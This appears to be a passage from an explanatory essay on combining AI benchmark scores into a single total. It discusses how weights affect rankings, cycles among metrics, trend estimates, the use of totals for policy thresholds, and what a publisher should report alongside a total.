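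Zhang and Hardt call these changes irrelevant because they preserve the order of models on each task, but that is debatable for averages. Random answers shrink the gaps between models on a task and so reduce its weight in the average. The test allowed as many as 99% of a task's answers to be random, which almost removes the task. The result for averages is better read as a measure of how much the ranking depends on the weights, which affect the order only when tasks rank the models differently.

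A metric belongs in a family only if it measures something the others do not, so the metrics in a family will often rank systems differently. Adding them into a single score therefore gives the least stable totals for the families whose profiles are most informative.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Arrow* that the problem does not always arise, because real rankings don't take every possible form. They treat measures such as accuracy, speed and length of answer as voters that rank the models. Majority votes give a consistent order if the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. In one set of tests covering 57 subjects, this pattern held for every subject in 41% of the combinations of models and measures they tried. But in 51 of the subjects, they found three measures that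 produced a circle like the one above. Testers can run the same check on their own data before combining rankings.

### What a total is good for

A single scale is useful for tracking change. For example, Epoch AI used its index to detect that the highest score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. But a trend also depends on the distances between models' scores, which can change even when the ranking barely does. *The Price of Intelligence* estimates that the price of AI of a given quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. When the study excluded benchmarks that models might have trained on, the ranking of models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.998), but the estimated trend moved by 0.49 log points a year.

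A total is also easier to communicate, because most readers of a news report don't have time to weigh nine scores. A total with weights fixed in advance stops developers from advertising only the tests on which their models did best.

A total score can provide the yes-or-no answer that a policy threshold needs, so a regulator might use it to decide which models to examine more closely. But it would be a poor way to detect a specific danger. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI system able to engineer a pandemic or attack critical infrastructure could arrive before AGI. A rule about such dangers should limit the relevant ability, however low the total is. A rule about who may sell a general assistant might set a minimum for each ability.

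Whoever publishes a total should publish the following beside it:

- every component score, with its margin of error
- the rule of combination and the weights, with the reasons for them
- the totals under other reasonable weights
- the version of each test, with the scores of some of the same models on the previous version
- the settings and cost, since Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on version 5 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, for ten times the price per task

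For GPT-5, a short version could give a total of 57%, a range of 50% to 66% under the alternative weights above, and a score of 0% for long-term memory storage.
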